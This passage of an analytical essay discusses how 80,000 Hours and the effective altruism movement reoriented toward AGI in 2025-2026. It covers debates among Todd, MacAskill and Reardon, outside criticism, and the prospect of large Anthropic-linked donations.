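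Several readers wanted to preserve the charity's reputation as a neutral adviser, so they proposed launching the AGI work under another name and keeping a smaller version of the old 80,000 Hours, with its thirteen years of refinement and its search traffic. Staff said they had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that building an audience would take time they didn't think they had. They also said the existing site failed to convey how urgent they thought AI was. The charity calls itself "cause-impartial", meaning it will recommend whichever cause it thinks does the most good, whereas its critics valued it for helping people who might reach a different answer.

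The change may have made 80,000 Hours more honest about its focus on AI. In the comments, its chief of staff, Jess Binksmith, hoped that an explicit focus would make its views clearer to readers. Someone replying to BiologyTranslated argued more bluntly that EA institutions had steered people towards AI for years, and that young people could judge an open policy more easily than a hidden one.

BiologyTranslated was more troubled by the lack of warning, and had seen no public consultation. Another commenter replied that 80,000 Hours is independent and that several months' notice would have achieved little. The student answered that notice would have given Probably Good and others time to expand, and university groups time to replace course materials. This seems right, particularly as the charity had been discussing the change for over a year. Staff said they had published the strategy partly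 so that others could adjust, but by then the decision was final. Bowerman apologised to a reader upset by the announcement, and said he regretted not doing more to soften it. He later posted an account of what each programme would deliver, after readers asked how the services would change.

Readers also asked what would happen to the charity's credibility if AI stalled. A staff member accepted that its reputation might suffer, but thought a stall would probably be better for the world, and that 80,000 Hours should say what it believed while admitting its uncertainty. Another reader proposed that the charity commit in advance to returning to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a set level or models failed a specified test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said in the announcement that it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, but it named no test and set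 a fairly high bar for changing course. AI has not stalled since, so the charity has not needed such a commitment. Making one would still be worthwhile, because Todd's argument implies that it should be clear by about 2032 whether AI will stall.

### Where things stood in 2026

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours made one exception for general careers advice. It went ahead with a commercial edition of its careers guide because the text was almost finished, a publisher had signed it, and staff hoped it would reach new readers. That edition became Todd's 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which he promoted largely by talking about AI. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, began from the premise that AI would be "a big deal" and asked what individuals could do about it.

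On 80,000 Hours' podcast, Todd said AI was still a long way from being able to do most jobs and couldn't play Pokémon better than most children. But he worried that automated AI research might compress five years of progress into one and produce digital workers able to do almost any job on a computer. In his October update, he reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had since finished one of the Pokémon games in 50 hours, which is about as good as a person.

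In the interview, Todd considers outcomes ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. The episode's summary, *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, says that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. For people who want to move quickly, Todd recommends doing some essential reading, taking a short course, and then asking people at the organisations they hope to join what to do over the next three months.

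By October Todd put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. In that article AGI means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He gave very rough odds for three scenarios:

- a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years
- a 30% chance that it takes longer but arrives before 2036
- a 30% chance of something else, including a long wait

He warned that each figure could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

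In the earlier illustration, suppose preparation comes too late in the fast scenario but is useful in the other two, which gives it a 60% chance of being useful under these odds. A graduate who really could become ten times more influential would expect six units of work from preparing and one from acting now, and should prepare unless early work is worth more than six times as much. An official who could gain only 30% more influence would expect 0.78 units from preparing and should act now. Someone who could double their influence would expect 1.2 units from preparing, which is too close to one to settle the choice with odds this rough.

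## Other views of what effective altruism should become

Todd has told people in EA to recheck their plans, but he hasn't said much about what the movement itself should become. Several others have tried to answer that since the start of 2025. Most share his belief that AI will matter enormously, but they disagree about whether EA should take on more problems, return to the ones it began with, or give way to AI safety.

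### MacAskill's wider agenda

William MacAskill wanted EA to help with the whole transition to a society with AGI, which he thought involved far more than AI safety. He set out this view in an October 2025 Forum post, which grew out of a memo for a meeting of EA organisers. He disagreed with two attitudes he had encountered. Some people in AI safety saw EA as a legacy movement that had pointed to AI early and could now fade away, while others wanted it to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

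Even if engineers learn to make AI do what they intend, people will still have to decide what character it should have and whether AI systems have welfare. They will also need ways to stop someone using AI to seize power or flood public debate with persuasion. MacAskill thought these problems were together at least as important as technical safety and biological risks, and far more neglected. He estimated that a technical safety researcher could start at about $1 million a year, including equity, while there were almost no ways to start working in many of the newer areas. He also thought the newer areas suited people from EA, who are used to unpopular questions and changing their minds.

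He suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly outside the classic causes, rising to 30% or more, and that about half of EA's online debate should be about the transition. In a community of 10,000, 15% would be 1,500 people, which is a lot for fields that, by his own account, can't yet take in many newcomers. He expected most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch later, so the 15% looks more like a target for several years from now.

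MacAskill agreed with Todd that short timelines make recruiting less valuable, because recruits take years to become useful. He thought improving EA's culture now mattered more than growth, and sketched the reason with a formula from economics:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good that EA does, K its money, L its labour, and A the quality of the culture, institutions and knowledge that turn money and labour into results. In this version, 10% more of both inputs is worth as much as a 10% better culture. MacAskill's case also needs his assumption that returns diminish as the movement grows. The EA leaders' survey that Todd once cited gives a rough idea of how fast. If ten times the resources produce three times the impact, doubling both money and people adds only about 39% to the impact. Making 39% better use of what EA already has would do as much good, but nobody has shown that a change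 of culture could achieve that, and MacAskill says it is hard to measure.

One reader thought he undervalued people who were already doing good work, and warned against moving them to the next big idea just as their experience began to produce results. MacAskill replied that movements often lose much of their potential impact by sticking to old priorities.

MacAskill disagrees with Todd mainly about where the work should happen. Todd has leaned towards other movements and communities built around particular causes, whereas MacAskill thinks a changed EA is more promising than a new movement for these problems.

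### Whether AI has settled EA's question

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, worried in a 2025 Substack post about people who had called themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. He sees EA's central question as how to do the most good, and AI safety as one possible answer. In his view, someone who adopts AI safety without asking that question has no good way to choose between preventing human extinction and preventing petty scams, since both can count as AI safety. Reardon had met people who had finished an introductory AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone was worried about extinction.

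He also thought organisations could lose their purpose while trying to become influential. They soften their message to win allies, they hire people who never shared the original aim, and after a few years nobody is left who wants to use the influence as planned. He saw 80,000 Hours' new focus on AGI as the clearest sign that EA's leaders thought the analysis was finished.

Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' web programme, shared several of his worries but said he had misread the strategy. She argued that every organisation needs a practical stand-in for "the good", and that 80,000 Hours had changed its own from career changes in general to careers that help AGI go well. Her team still wanted readers to learn impartiality and to compare the scale of problems, even though this made the website more complicated and would lose some readers. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing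 AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment.

That is a good answer to the charge that 80,000 Hours had stopped thinking, but a weaker one to Reardon's main complaint, because all three problems Bowerman compared are about AI. An organisation can keep asking which AI problem is worst without reconsidering whether a talented person should work on factory farming instead.

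By March 2026 Reardon was more optimistic. He predicted that EA's flag would "fly high and proud" within a few years, and announced a project to revive local EA communities. He thought it had been sensible to try building a professional AI safety field without EA's philosophy or customs, but that the collapse of FTX had turned this experiment into "the only lifeboat in a storm". He believed such a field could hire competent people, but doubted that it would produce leaders who could find better ideas than its founders had. He said the most impressive people he knew had usually started by asking how to do good, then spent years arguing about the answer.

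In 2023, Todd advised treating EA as one part of a normal life, while Reardon wants it to shape what kind of person someone becomes. A commenter under Reardon's essay doubted that this could work in a community that had already chosen to focus on AI, since people can't value the tools above the conclusions and also treat one conclusion as settled. Another pointed out that half of the potential audience thinks AI is the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped, so it is hard to run a course for both. Reardon answered that EA should be where people go to form such views.

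### Other causes in a world with AI

Tobias Häberli posted a less demanding proposal on the Forum in January 2025. He thought the community had split into people working on AI safety because they expected transformative AI, and people working on other causes as if it weren't coming. He wanted people in every cause to assume that AI would probably reshape the world within 10 to 15 years, and to check whether their projects would still make sense. He did not want everyone to move to AI safety.

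In one reply, a reader argued that if people survive the arrival of transformative AI, farming as we know it will probably disappear, so today's campaigns for better farm conditions may do little for animals in the long run. An animal advocate answered that most people are nearly indifferent to animal suffering and that AI might lock in their indifference, so campaigners should try to influence AI developers now. On global health, readers pointed to trials in Nigeria and Ghana that reported large gains from AI tutors.

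Todd uses a similar argument to help people decide whether to switch to AI, while Häberli uses it to improve the work of people who don't switch. Häberli's test takes little effort and is worth applying even for someone who thinks AGI is decades away.

People who would put poverty first see EA's founding idea as the belief that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's. The Substack essay *The sad decline of effective altruism* says the movement's present culture betrays that idea. It argues that a "luxury effective altruism" has emerged while global poverty has fallen out of favour, and that members now use EA to feel superior to ordinary people. The best reason for keeping poverty and animals at the centre is that the suffering is certain and donors can often check whether their money helped, which nobody can do for most work on AI risk. Todd thinks the case for AI outweighs that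 advantage.

### Critics outside the movement

Some outsiders think the charitable work was always bait. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes a 2012 comment in which MacAskill said that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animals and are often then convinced by arguments about existential risk. The comment shows that leaders noticed the pattern early, but people persuaded by an argument haven't necessarily been tricked.

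In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis accepted that bed nets are a good use of money but complained that EA spends too little on them. Davis counted nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development, out of roughly $840 million in grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. He thought much of the AI money paid for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the same subculture.

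Davis also argued that AI safety fails EA's own tests, because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe and because a field that includes Anthropic, a company worth $1.5 trillion, is not neglected. But Anthropic's value reflects what investors expect it to earn from selling AI, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making AI safe. Davis has a stronger argument when he says that some safety research has also made AI more capable, which many people in EA accept. That is a reason to be selective about technical research, but it applies much less to MacAskill's work on coups or AI welfare.

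A week after the article appeared, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would greatly increase their support for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends health programmes in poor countries. With the $1 billion already promised for 2026, this brings the total to $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion for extra work on malaria. The $1 billion for 2026 alone exceeds the total of the 2025 grants that Davis counted. AI grants may also be growing quickly, so Jacobin could still be right about the proportions, but it is no longer plausible that EA's largest funder treats global health as an afterthought.

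### The money from Anthropic

Reid attributed the increase partly to the expectation that other donors, many of whom work at Anthropic, will soon have much more to give to such programmes. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, then an estimated $3.7 billion each, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. When the company went public in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

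Employees may also give a great deal. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic matched some early staff's donations three to one. The company says about half its employees take part in matching. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and a fall in the share price before then would shrink their gifts.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to causes that EA favours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from March 2026, notes that Amodei and his sister Daniela have distanced themselves from EA. Nearly 30 employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco that February. That was more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers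 combined, but a small share of Anthropic's staff, who numbered 5,300 by November. Pollard reported that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its own charitable fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation value. It would be a mistake to count this as money for EA, because Anthropic will own the fund outright and gave help for workers hurt by AI as one example of what it might pay for.

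### Whether AI safety still needs EA

AI safety now has its own fellowships, student groups and employers. MacAskill still thinks people with EA habits do much better work in it than others, and quotes a colleague's list of prominent researchers who have some link to the movement. The list is weak evidence for this, because most people who took AI risk seriously ten years ago had heard the arguments in or near EA. The list shows that EA helped build the field, but not that the field would suffer without EA now.

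High salaries can attract engineers without help from a moral movement. EA could be most useful in recruiting people for jobs that pay badly or annoy the AI companies, such as campaigning for a pause or auditing a developer's safety claims, provided its money doesn't come mainly from the companies' owners.

That condition is getting harder to meet. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes a Forum user who expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which Todd advises, accepts money from large AI developers. Williams (2026) concludes in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that people outside the movement should take the lead.

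Hundreds of rich Anthropic employees would bring the variety of judgement that Todd wanted from new funders in 2024, but most of their fortunes would still depend on Anthropic's value. Relying on their money could therefore be a worse problem for AI safety than relying on one foundation. Groups that check Anthropic's work would be wise to follow METR's example.

### Concentrated or broad effort

The argument over concentration often treats money and people as if they were the same. An engineer who works on AI safety can't also run a malaria programme, but a donor with $10 million can support both. As the best AI projects fill up, the next dollar does less there, and bed nets look better by comparison. Extra money therefore strengthens the case for spreading grants widely, even if Todd is right that more people should work directly on AI. (MacAskill expects the difference to shrink once charities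 can pay for AI to do much of their work.)

Coefficient Giving has already started to spend this way. Besides its promises to GiveWell, it has committed future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to bed nets, the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of EA, told Pollard that the AI fortunes were a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

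The community may still become narrower even if it funds many causes generously, because people working on most of them could have little reason to take part. A researcher who doesn't work on AI complained under Reardon's essay that funding outside AI had "dried up". Another commenter replied that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had moved $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022, and that EA's animal welfare fund was aiming to double its yearly income to $20 million. The researcher admitted exaggerating but had other complaints. Most of the people the researcher now met at conferences could not help with the work, and Forethought, a research group that had once brought doctoral students from many fields to Oxford, had turned to AI.

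### Using the EA name

MacAskill thinks EA's leaders became too worried about public relations after FTX, and he wants experienced people to speak openly about their ties to the movement. He argues that EA will be controversial whatever it does, so a little more controversy would do little harm. In 2023, Todd advised groups seeking broad appeal to keep their distance from the EA brand. Both men accept that EA will not be popular with everyone.

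MacAskill's argument looks too relaxed given the events of 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration attacked EA that September for promoting AI "doom". Pirate Wires (2026) described EA as a movement that asks Americans to care less about America. A hostile government can shut an AI policy group out of meetings, which is more serious than an unfriendly column.

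Avoiding the EA name doesn't always help, though. The Amodeis have tried to distance themselves from EA, but Olson reported that a former White House official still circulated a 2010 post in which Dario Amodei compared the deaths of adults and infants. Large donations will attract more of this attention, and journalists will look up the donors whether or not a charity mentions EA. A new organisation with no such history has more to gain from a neutral name than Anthropic does, as long as it answers honestly when asked who funds it.

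It is too early to judge Reardon's prediction. In April, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) covered a club that University of Pennsylvania students have revived under the EA name, but one club is little evidence. The name is useful to a student group that actually compares poverty, animals and AI, because it shows newcomers that the choice of problem is still open. An AI policy group has already chosen its problem, so it gets much less benefit from the name to offset the trouble it brings.
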